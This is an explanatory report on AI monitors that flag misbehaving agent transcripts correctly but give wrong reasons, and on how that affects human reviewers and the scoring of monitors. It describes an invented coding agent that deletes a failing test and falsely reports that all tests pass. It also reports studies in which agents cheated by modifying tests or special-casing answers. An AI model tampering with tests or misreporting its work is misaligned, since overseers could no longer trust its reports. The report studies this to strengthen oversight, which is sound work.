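# When an AI monitor flags the right case for the wrong reason: effects on human reviewers and on how monitors are scored

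## What it means to flag correctly for the wrong reason

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser. Agents sometimes cheat, break rules or do damage, and they produce more text than people have time to read. Companies therefore use a second AI model, the monitor, to read the record of an agent's work and pick out suspicious cases for a person to review. The monitor usually gives a reason for each case, and sometimes that reason is wrong even though the case does deserve attention.

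*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a process in which monitors review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. Both the monitoring and the human review happen after the agent has acted.

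### What a monitor produces

A monitor's output can include a suspicion score, a flag and a rationale. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a study of models with hidden objectives, has its monitor consider whether a human supervisor ought to see the behaviour and then give a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the monitor has no idea. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies agents under pressure from other agents to break a rule, has its monitor give a score from 0 to 10 with written reasoning. An operator can turn scores into flags by choosing a threshold. Other monitors answer yes or no directly.

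The rationale is whatever the monitor gives to support its flag, such as a written explanation, a quoted passage or a step number. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the documentation for a tool that asks a model questions about a transcript, includes a complete sample output for the question of whether an assistant refused a user's request. The output contains the answer "yes", a two-sentence explanation and a link to the numbered message where the refusal occurs. The tool's standard prompt includes a request for message numbers so that readers can tell which part of the transcript the explanation refers to.

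An output like this draws on two abilities, detection and attribution. Detection is telling which transcripts contain misbehaviour, and attribution is identifying what the misbehaviour was and where in the transcript it happened. A monitor can be good at detection and poor at attribution. The monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempts both, since it labels individual actions as well as whole transcripts.

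### One transcript and five rationales

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop's checkout page round discounts incorrectly. The transcript has 40 steps. The agent reads the code, changes the rounding function at step 18 and, at step 22, deletes a temporary folder it had made. At step 27 it runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works correctly, and one of them fails. The agent tries another change and the same test fails again. At step 31 the agent deletes the failing test. The remaining tests pass, and at step 40 the agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that every test passes, but the bug is still there.

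The example is invented, but the behaviour is common enough. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. The agents had instructions not to change the tests and to stop if they found a faulty one. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the tasks in one set. In another set, Anthropic's Claude models cheated mainly by modifying the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, still lists tampering with tests among the shortcuts that can earn an agent an undeserved reward.

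Any flag on the 40-step transcript is correct because the transcript contains misbehaviour. A correct rationale might read: "At step 31 the agent deleted a test that had failed twice. The bug remains, and the final report doesn't mention the deletion." A reviewer who opens step 31 will find the deletion there.

Now suppose the rationale reads, "At step 22 the agent deleted files to make the tests pass." This rationale is mislocated, meaning that it names the wrong step. A reviewer who checks step 22 finds the agent cleaning up its own temporary folder. The harm depends partly on the wording. If the monitor had described the deleted test accurately and only gotten the step number wrong, a patient reviewer could search for the deletion and find it.

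A rationale can also name the right step but misdescribe what happened there: "At step 31 the agent wrote the expected answer into the rounding function." Zhong and colleagues call this form of cheating special-casing, but it is not what this agent did. They found that making test files read-only prevents agents from modifying tests but does not stop special-casing. A team that believed the rationale could therefore decide against making the files read-only, even though that would have worked here.

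A monitor can also support a correct flag with a remark that is true but irrelevant, such as "The agent left no comments in its code and ran the tests more often than necessary." Neither of those things is misbehaviour. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of AI models that judge pairs of answers, gives no credit for such remarks. One answer in each pair contains a planted error, and the judge's rationale earns credit only if it points out that specific error. It earns nothing for saying generally that one answer is better or for criticising a different error.

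Finally, the monitor may report an event that never happened, such as "At step 35 the agent sent the customer list to an outside server." In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn that automated readers of transcripts sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it clearly does not. They advise making the model cite the relevant section, which reduces these false claims and gives a human something to check. Citations help most against invented events. Step 22 did happen and the comments are in fact missing, so a monitor could cite a real passage for either of those rationales and still be wrong.

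All five rationales come with the same correct flag, so counting flags does not distinguish between them. When Zhong and colleagues ran two 2025 models as monitors over transcripts of successful cheating, the monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on short programming problems and 42 to 65 percent on larger projects. These are detection rates, so a monitor could reach the same figures even if it blamed step 22 every time.

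Some rationales are hard to classify as right or wrong. A rationale that mentions only the false report at step 40 is true and relevant, but it omits the deletion that made the report false. Whether it counts as correct depends on the ground truth, which is the label that whoever scores the monitor has chosen to treat as correct.

### Verdict and rationale as separate questions

The verdict can be right or wrong, and so can the rationale, which gives four combinations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) names each one in a study of doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays with AI advice. The table applies those names to flags on coding transcripts.

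| | Rationale right | Rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag right** | The agent deleted a failing test, and the rationale names the deletion at step 31. ("Convincing") | The agent deleted a failing test, and the rationale blames the tidying at step 22. ("Confusing") |
| **Flag wrong** | The programmer had asked the agent to remove an outdated test, and the rationale accurately reports the removal as suspicious. ("Misleading") | The agent fixed the bug properly, and the rationale reports an upload that never happened. ("Revealing") |

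This report is about the upper right cell of the table, where the flag is correct but the rationale is wrong. The table omits misbehaviour that the monitor misses, because the reviewer then receives neither a flag nor a rationale.

The names describe how an explanation affects a reader. A bad explanation of bad advice is called "revealing" because it can help the reader notice the mistake. Whether real readers respond this way is an empirical question. Real explanations also often mix true and false statements, so they don't fit neatly into the four cells. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7, then split the explanations at the median. A "wrong" explanation in their study is therefore one in the lower half, which is a milder failing than describing an upload that never happened.

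Researchers came fairly late to the upper right cell, where the advice is correct but the explanation is not. In a paper on explainable AI (XAI), *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier work had concentrated on incorrect AI advice and that few studies allowed for this combination. Some researchers now produce such cases deliberately. In a test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), one model answers a question correctly but presents a false explanation as true, and the test checks whether a model acting as evaluator notices the flaw.

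### Correctness and faithfulness

A reader can take a monitor's rationale as a description of the transcript or as an account of how the monitor reached its verdict. The rationale is correct if the description fits the transcript, and faithful if the account fits the process that produced the verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Kayser and colleagues explicitly distinguish both from correctness. Morrison and colleagues, however, count unfaithful explanations as one form of imperfect XAI, so their term covers more than factual error.

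A rationale can be correct without being faithful. Imagine that the 40-step transcript begins with the line "previously flagged", left over from an earlier check. The monitor flags the transcript and gives the correct rationale about step 31. Someone removes the line and runs the monitor again, and it no longer flags the transcript. The line had changed the verdict, but the rationale didn't mention it.

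Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran this kind of test on language models that compare two summaries of a document. They kept the summaries fixed and changed the labels indicating whether a language model or an older method had written each one. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. A judge that relied on the texts alone should give the same ranking and much the same explanation every time. Instead, they found that the labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' rationales. The size of the effect may not carry over to monitors of agents, but the method would.

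In the opposite case, the rationale is faithful but false. The monitor misidentifies the temporary folder at step 22 as the test folder, flags the transcript because of that error, and writes a rationale that accurately reports its mistaken interpretation.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that comes close to this. A language model examining computer code for security flaws claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C language, would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim is false because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character. All three AI judges accepted the model's analysis, even though they had the reference answer, while two human reviews rejected it.

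There is only partial evidence that the false analysis was faithful, meaning that it reflected the model's computation. When Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal linked to the model's identification of vulnerabilities, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This suggests some connection between the model's written reasoning and its answers in general, but it does not show that this particular analysis was faithful, and they do not treat the result as a full validation.

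The two properties also need different checks. A reviewer can test correctness by opening step 31, but nobody can test faithfulness by reading the transcript. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. Assurances about one property therefore do not cover the other. Anthropic says in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that it believes its monitors' written reasoning is "reasonably faithful", but a monitor that misread step 22 and recorded the misreading would also fit that description.

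Correctness is more useful to a reviewer deciding a single flag. Faithfulness matters more to anyone judging how the monitor will do on other transcripts, because a monitor that depends on a stray line will fail when that line is absent.

### Two ways to go wrong with a correct flag

In research on how people use AI advice, the standard terms for the two basic mistakes are overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses these definitions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. The 2025 paper also distinguishes reliance from trust. A reviewer may distrust a monitor and still confirm its flags because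 the queue is long.

When the flag is correct, the only mistake a reviewer can make about the verdict is to reject it, which is underreliance rather than overreliance. The reviewer opens step 22, sees an agent deleting its own temporary files, and dismisses the case as a false alarm. The failing test stays deleted and the shop keeps miscalculating discounts.

A false rationale can also mislead a reviewer who confirms the flag. Suppose the reviewer believes the rationale about the customer list. The verdict is right, but the company spends an afternoon looking for a data leak that never happened, and the agent can still delete tests. In effect, the reviewer received two pieces of advice, a correct verdict and a false rationale, and relied too much on the rationale. To accept the verdict but reject the rationale, the reviewer would have to check steps other than the one the rationale cites.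 An experiment that records only whether people confirm or dismiss the flag would count this case as a success, despite the search for a nonexistent leak.

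## How a wrong reason could change what a reviewer decides

A wrong reason can cause trouble when a reviewer checks the flag, when someone tries to fix the flagged problem, and when the next flag arrives. One reviewer might reject a correct flag because the reason given is bad, while another might miss the error and come to trust the monitor too much.

### From a wrong reason to a bad outcome

Most directly, a wrong reason could lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag, as when the reviewer of the checkout transcript finds step 22 harmless and closes the case. The reviewer sensibly checked the monitor's claim and found it false, but was mistaken to conclude that the flag must be wrong too. People seem to reason this way. In experiments from the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants described using logical fallacies in an AI system's explanation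 as cues to how reliable its decision was.

A misplaced cue can also make the real problem look harmless. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people with no medical background to find masses in mammograms. They added a red box to some of the images, as cancer-detection software does. Participants missed the most cancers when the box marked an empty area and the cancer was elsewhere. When they noticed a cancer outside the box, they were more likely to misjudge it as benign.

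A reviewer with a long queue may not open step 22. Since the flag is correct, confirming it unread gives the right verdict, but the false rationale goes into the record unchallenged. A written rationale may make reviewers more likely to skip that check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) argues that sources make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that surface signals such as quotations influenced people's trust, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right. A rationale that quotes step 22 word for word would have the same surface appeal.

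Reviewers can also stop looking too soon. Suppose the rationale mentions only the false report at step 40. The reviewer finds it, confirms the flag and never scrolls back to the deleted test. In radiology, a reader who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another, an effect called "satisfaction of search". Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some obvious and some faint. Sixty volunteers found 58.3 percent of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1 percent of those that appeared with an obvious one. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5 and 50.0 percent. When volunteers missed a faint face, they had searched for about 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious one, and 16.5 seconds if the faint face was alone. Volunteers who tended to quit sooner missed more faces.

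Early stopping may be only part of the explanation. A review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, found mixed evidence for it and some support for two rival explanations. A first find may prime people to look for similar things, or it may use up attention and memory. Priming would sometimes help a reviewer of transcripts. Someone who has just read about deleted files at step 22 might keep looking for deletions and come across step 31. In all of these studies, people found the first target themselves, whereas a monitor gives the reviewer a first finding that may be false.

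After the reviewer confirms a flag, somebody has to repair the damage and stop it from happening again. A wrong reason at this stage resembles a wrong guess about a software bug. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) found that incorrect hypotheses led developers to investigate irrelevant information and blocked their progress. In their controlled experiment, showing 20 developers where the fault was did not help, but offering possible explanations of it made them six times more likely to succeed. On its own, that result would suggest that a wrong description of the fault does more harm than a wrong location, but location did matter in a study of 36 professional developers described in the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), where lists of suspicious code made debugging faster and more effective. Most of those developers started from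 the list before inspecting the code, so a wrong list would have sent them to the wrong place first.

Finally, a wrong reason can affect how a reviewer handles later flags. A reviewer who has caught several bad reasons may start dismissing the monitor's flags without reading them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which studies AI systems that adapt to a user's level of trust, treats this disregard of sound advice as a problem of low trust. But if reviewers learn only that the flags they confirmed were correct, they may come to trust the monitor's reasons as well, although nobody has checked them.

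Some evidence suggests that people judge an adviser by its reasons as well as its verdicts. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday moral dilemmas and a choice of three AI advisers. The most popular adviser, with 40 percent of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended against the decision those values favoured. That preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks. The result applies only loosely to monitors, because disagreeing about values is different from making a factual error.

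### The cost of checking

A reviewer's decision to open the cited step depends partly on how much work it takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit of getting the answer right. On this account, overreliance is a choice, and an explanation reduces it only by making the answer easier to check. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may as well accept the answer or do the task alone.

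A formula from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, makes this trade-off explicit. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and working out the case alone costs λ points of effort. Write h for the probability that the person would get the case right alone. A rational person then accepts the AI's answer whenever their confidence in it is at least

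h − λ / (1 + β).

Suppose a reviewer never errs when reading a transcript in full (h = 1), and β = 1. If reading subtracts 0.1 points, the reviewer should accept a flag unread only when at least 95 percent confident in it. If reading subtracts 0.5 points, 75 percent is enough. Longer transcripts therefore make it more reasonable to accept a flag unread, even for a careful person.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, either a path highlighted on the maze or a written list of moves like "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted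 wrong suggestions.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are laborious to solve. The written list, which people had to trace onto the maze themselves, led to more overreliance than the highlighted path and worked no better than a suggestion with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the final experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation, and they gave up about 19 credits more for the highlighted path than for the written list.

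These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters when the AI is wrong. They don't show how people treat a right answer with a wrong reason, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately paired every correct exit with a correct path to keep faulty explanations from affecting the results. They also measured only overreliance, which isn't always the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to adopt correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right.

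Reasons that are easy to check help protect reviewers from false flags, but they could also lead reviewers to reject a correct flag that gives a wrong reason. If the monitor cites a step number, the reviewer can check it in seconds, as with the highlighted path, and may dismiss the flag if that step turns out to be harmless. If the monitor instead writes something vague about suspicious file operations, the reviewer might confirm the flag without looking.

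In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. Retrieved passages and written explanations both made checking more efficient. But the explanations led people to rely more on the AI and miss errors, while the passages tended to make them rely on it too little.

### What a failed check proves

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard of success is complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An account of how the AI reached its answer may be useful for debugging the AI, but they think it rarely helps with a single decision.

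Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 experimental tasks from earlier research. They classified the explanations in 24 of these as not enabling verification. In 21 of the 24, the team did not reach complementary performance. In the other three it did, but it performed equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining five tasks had explanations that did enable verification, and all five showed complementary performance. They classified the tasks after the results were published, so the table illustrates their theory better than it tests it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also concluded from earlier work that a person's ability to independently verify a claim predicts reliance better than the presence of an explanation does.

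Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, you can check a proposed path through a maze by following it, even though finding one may require trying every passage. Similarly, a correct rationale for flagging the checkout transcript lets the reviewer read the failed test at step 27 and the deletion at step 31 instead of all 40 steps.

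However, checking the rationale can confirm a flag but can't show that it is false. If a proposed path through a maze runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. Similarly, if step 22 is harmless, the rationale is wrong, but the other 39 steps remain unexamined. To show that the flag is false, the reviewer would have to read the whole transcript, which is the work the monitor was meant to save.

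Fok and Weld list "right for the wrong reason" among the ways explanations fail. A person who sees a wrong explanation for a correct answer may reject the answer, and a person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch. An imperfect explanation can still help. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90 percent of a path through a maze could make checking easy enough to be useful. The same may be true of a rationale that gets only the step number wrong.

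### A model of confirmed cases

A simple calculation shows how much dismissal could matter. Take a set of transcripts that all contain misbehaviour. Let d be the share that the monitor flags, and a the share of those flags that come with a right rationale. Reviewers confirm a fraction r of the flags with right rationales and a fraction w of the flags with wrong ones. The share of harmful transcripts that reviewers end up confirming is

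d × [a × r + (1 − a) × w].

This example compares two invented monitors on 100 harmful transcripts. Monitor A flags 90 of them, 60 with the right reason and 30 with a wrong one. Monitor B flags 80, all with the right reason. Reviewers confirm 95 percent of flags with right reasons, so r = 0.95. The table shows how many cases reviewers confirm at different values of w.

| Value of w | Confirmed with monitor A | Confirmed with monitor B |
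|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85.5 | 76 |
| 0.70 | 78 | 76 |
| 0.63 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.50 | 72 | 76 |
| 0.25 | 64.5 | 76 |

At w = 0.70, monitor A's lead of ten flags shrinks to a lead of two confirmed cases. B has 20 more flags with right reasons than A, which yield 19 more confirmed cases. To break even, A needs 19 confirmed cases from its 30 flags with wrong reasons, so w must be 19/30, or about 0.63. For any value of r, A stays ahead as long as reviewers confirm its wrong-reason flags more than two-thirds as often as its right-reason flags.

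If A flagged the same 90 transcripts but gave the right reason every time, reviewers would confirm 85.5 of them instead of 78. With its current mix of right and wrong reasons, A would have to flag almost 99 of the 100 transcripts for reviewers to confirm as many.

In this model, flags with wrong reasons are better than no flags, since reviewers confirm some of them. That changes if wrong reasons damage trust in the monitor as a whole. Suppose reviewers become wary of A and confirm only 90 percent of its right-reason flags, with w still at 0.70. A then yields 75 confirmed cases, fewer than B.

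Bansal and colleagues argued similarly that, for AI advice in general, the most accurate system doesn't necessarily make the best human-AI team. On one artificial dataset, they trained a system to maximise the expected payoff of a simulated team, and that payoff rose even though the system's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points. On all four real datasets, however, the payoff the simulated team actually earned went down.

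Experiments that pair correct advice with wrong explanations can help estimate a realistic value of w. Breast screening offers a rough analogue. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), radiologists read mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. They recalled 82 percent of the women whose cancer the software had marked in the right place. Subtraction from the study's totals shows that they recalled 21 of the 85 women with cancer (25 percent) whose marks were all somewhere else. With those values, monitor A would yield about 56 confirmed cases and monitor B about 65.

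The gap is almost certainly larger than the effect of a misplaced mark. The cancers that the software missed were probably also harder for people to see, and many of the mammograms were taken years before the diagnosis. The radiologists had also noted their own findings before looking at any marks.

### When a wrong reason costs nothing

If a system automatically halts an agent when the monitor flags it, nobody reads the rationale before the decision. Only d matters for the verdict, and monitor A leads 90 to 80. A wrong reason also doesn't affect the verdict if the reviewer reads every flagged transcript in full and judges it independently. Then w equals r, and A leads 85.5 to 76. w also equals r if the reviewer confirms every flag without reading anything, but that reviewer also confirms every false flag.

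Few reviewers have time to reread everything, but they may judge more independently if they skim the transcript before opening the rationale. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier experiments in which people relied too heavily on software marks, especially when the marks appeared with the image rather than after a first look.

Warnings are less dependable. Kunar and Watson told participants that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, participants given this warning missed fewer cancers outside the boxes and no more inside them. When only 10 percent of the images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Monitoring is more like the second case if most transcripts are harmless.

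### What the model leaves out

The model contains only harmful transcripts, but real monitors also flag benign ones. When w is high, reviewers are willing to confirm a flag even after finding its reason wrong, so they will confirm some false flags too. Removing the rationale wouldn't solve this. In *The message matters*, a message that a cancer was present, with no location, still led people to report cancers that weren't there.

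Flags on benign transcripts can also make dismissal look reasonable. Suppose monitor A flags 60 benign transcripts as well, all with reasons that fail when the reviewer checks them. With the 30 harmful transcripts flagged for wrong reasons, that makes 90 flags with failed reasons. A reviewer who dismisses all 90 is right about 60 and misses 30 real cases. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by how a case turned out and judging it by what the person could expect beforehand. Each of the 30 missed cases is an error by the first standard, but dismissing all 90 may be defensible by the second, unless missing a real case is much worse than spending time on a false one.

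The model also leaves out reviewers' time. Suppose checking a cited step takes two minutes and reading a whole transcript takes 30. Checking monitor B's 80 flags then takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer who checks every cited step, and reads the full transcript whenever the reason fails, needs 18 hours for monitor A's 90 correct flags. That is about 15 more hours for at most nine or ten more confirmed cases, and false flags would add to the time.

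Finally, confirming a case doesn't guarantee that the fault gets fixed. At w = 0.70, 21 of monitor A's 78 confirmed cases have a wrong reason. If the people who fix the problem follow the monitor's rationale, they can repair 57 of A's cases and 76 of B's. Some reviewers will have found the real fault themselves and corrected the record, but they would have to do so in 19 of those 21 cases for A to match B.

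## Experiments that pair correct advice with a wrong explanation

The calculation above depends heavily on w, the fraction of correct flags with wrong reasons that reviewers still confirm. Three experiments measured something similar, although none involved monitors or transcripts. In each, people did a task (identifying birds, naming architectural styles or solving logic puzzles) and received correct AI advice, sometimes with a sound explanation and sometimes with a wrong one.

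### Two measures of reliance

Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to identify 12 birds each from photographs. Participants first named the species on their own, then saw an AI model's answer with an explanation and gave a final answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about six birds and wrong about the other six. In each group of six, three of the model's answers came with a correct explanation and three with an incorrect one.

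Asking for an answer both before and after the advice makes it possible to separate two kinds of good judgement. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the correct advice ÷ all such cases

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong:

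relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all such cases

If someone misidentifies five birds that the AI identifies correctly, then adopts the AI's answer for four of them, their relative AI reliance is 0.8. The fifth bird is a case of underreliance. Relative AI reliance is the relevant measure for correct flags, because relative self-reliance describes how people handle wrong advice. Neither measure counts the mistake if a person and the AI both start with the right answer but the person switches to a wrong one because of a bad explanation.

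### Mismatched photographs and inaccurate descriptions

Each participant saw one of two kinds of explanation with the AI's answer. Sixty-nine people read a computer-generated sentence about the bird's colours and markings. The other 67 saw three photographs of the birds the model treated as most similar to the one in question, without species names.

Morrison and colleagues selected the wrong explanations from the output of an existing model, dropping the cases they could not agree on. A sentence counted as incorrect if any part of it contradicted a field guide's description of the species the AI had named. One sentence, for example, described a cerulean warbler as having a grey head, which the species doesn't have. A set of three photographs counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species. In one case the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed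 a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

The researchers used a short identification test to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. Mismatched photographs made non-experts much less willing to accept correct advice. Their relative AI reliance was 0.26 lower than with matching photographs (p = 0.01, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about one time in a hundred if the photographs made no difference). The gap among experts was 0.16, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.10).

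Inaccurate sentences had little effect. Non-experts' relative AI reliance was only 0.03 lower when the sentences were inaccurate, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.68). For experts, the published figures imply a difference of roughly 0.06 in one direction or the other.

The mismatch was probably easier to see in photographs than in written explanations. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people stopped relying on the AI when the pictures differed from the bird in front of them or from one another. Finding fault with a sentence about a grey head takes more knowledge, and many of the sentences were vague enough to fit several species. But the researchers caution against comparing the two formats directly, because the photographs and sentences carried different information and were wrong in different ways.

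Mismatched photographs also helped experts resist wrong advice. When experts had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer 57 percent of the time if the photographs were mismatched, but only 29 percent of the time if the photographs all showed the species the AI had named. The mismatch made experts warier of the AI whether its advice was right or wrong. The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, adding words like "definitely" to some and "might be" to others, and found no effect on either kind of reliance.

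In the same study, non-experts' final answers were right for 48.8 percent of birds when a sentence explanation was correct and 42.9 percent when it was incorrect. With photographs as explanations, the figures were 49.3 and 36.7 percent. These percentages combine birds the AI got right with birds it got wrong, so they can't be used as estimates of w.

They do provide a check on the reliance figures. Non-experts who saw photographs had identified only about 8 percent of the birds on their own, so nearly all of their correct final answers must have come from correct advice. A drop of 12.7 percentage points over all the birds therefore corresponds to about 25 points over the birds the AI got right, which fits the gap of 0.26. Among those who saw sentences, the drop was 10 answers out of 168. A gap of 0.03 in relative AI reliance would explain only two or three of those, so most of the loss probably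 came from birds the AI got wrong.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data from the original bird study and is not a replication. The number of participants, the split into experts and non-experts, the test scores and the accuracy figures are all identical. Analysing both formats together, the researchers again found that people followed correct advice more often when the explanation was also correct. They found no clear effect of the explanation's correctness on overall accuracy, possibly because wrong explanations lowered accuracy when the advice was right and raised it when the advice was wrong.

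The new analysis also grouped participants by whether they said they preferred to take in information as words or as images. Accuracy fell most with incorrect sentences among those who preferred words, who got 63.5 percent of answers right after correct sentences and 51.0 percent after incorrect ones. But the 69 people who read sentences were split into four such groups, so each group was small.

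### Advice that was always right

Half of the advice in the bird study was wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Don't be Fooled* by giving only correct advice. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Most people know little about how to tell these styles apart, so participants first read a short description of each, which they could reopen during the main task.

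Participants classified six pictures alone, then 12 in the main task, then another six alone. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 40. One group had no help, and another saw only the AI's classification. The other two saw the classification with an explanation, which was correct for one group and incorrect for the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. To get the incorrect ones, the researchers asked it for misleading explanations that used real elements of the picture but did not fit the classification.

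The table shows the results as percentages. The columns for knowledge, trust and effort come from a questionnaire at the end.

| Help in the main task | Correct in main task | Correct in later unaided test | Knowledge of the styles | Trust in the AI | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 35.4 |
| Advice alone | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 44.7 | 28.8 |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 28.3 |
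| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 | 47.1 | 33.6 |

Since the advice was always right, every wrong answer from someone who saw it was a rejection of correct advice. In the main task, people given correct explanations rejected the advice in 36 of 480 answers, and people given incorrect explanations rejected it in 67 of 480. By the usual definition, these rejections are underreliance, though Spitzer and colleagues interpret them as a sign of overreliance.

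The difference between correct and incorrect explanations is fairly clear (p = 0.02 after correcting for multiple comparisons). People who saw a false explanation rejected the advice 67 times, compared with 58 times for people who saw no explanation, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.29). With 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives little reason to think that reviewers would reject many more correct flags from a monitor that gave false rationales than from one that gave none.

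### What people learned from false explanations

Spitzer and colleagues were mainly interested in how people perform after the help stops. They argue that incorrect explanations cause a "misinformation effect", a term from memory research for how false information received after an event can distort a person's memory of it. In their version, people absorb a false explanation along with the right answer and then do worse on their own.

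The later unaided test supports this only weakly. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9.2 percentage points lower than those who had seen correct ones. The corrected p-value was 0.085, which is significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but not at the more usual 0.05. The difference between incorrect explanations and advice alone was about two points and not significant at either threshold. People who had seen incorrect explanations still scored 12 points higher than people who had received no help.

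The first test further weakens the case for a misinformation effect. From the first test to the last, people with incorrect explanations improved by only 2.5 points less than people with correct ones, which is nowhere near significant (p = 0.97). So about 6.7 of the 9.2 points separating the two groups at the end were already there before anyone saw an explanation. A test of six pictures is noisy, and the four groups' starting scores did not differ significantly. But much of the apparent effect could be due to the group with correct explanations starting with higher scores, which may also have contributed to the gap in the main task.

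To test their knowledge, participants were asked at the end to describe each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions for correctness. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen advice alone (p = 0.046). Their scores did not clearly differ from those of people who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.10) or received no help. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's grading may be biased.

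If the effect is real, a count of correct answers would miss the harm. Spitzer and colleagues describe participants as having made the right decisions for the wrong reasons. A reviewer who confirms the checkout flag because of the tidying at step 22 would likewise reach the right verdict, but might start treating the deletion of temporary folders as a sign of cheating.

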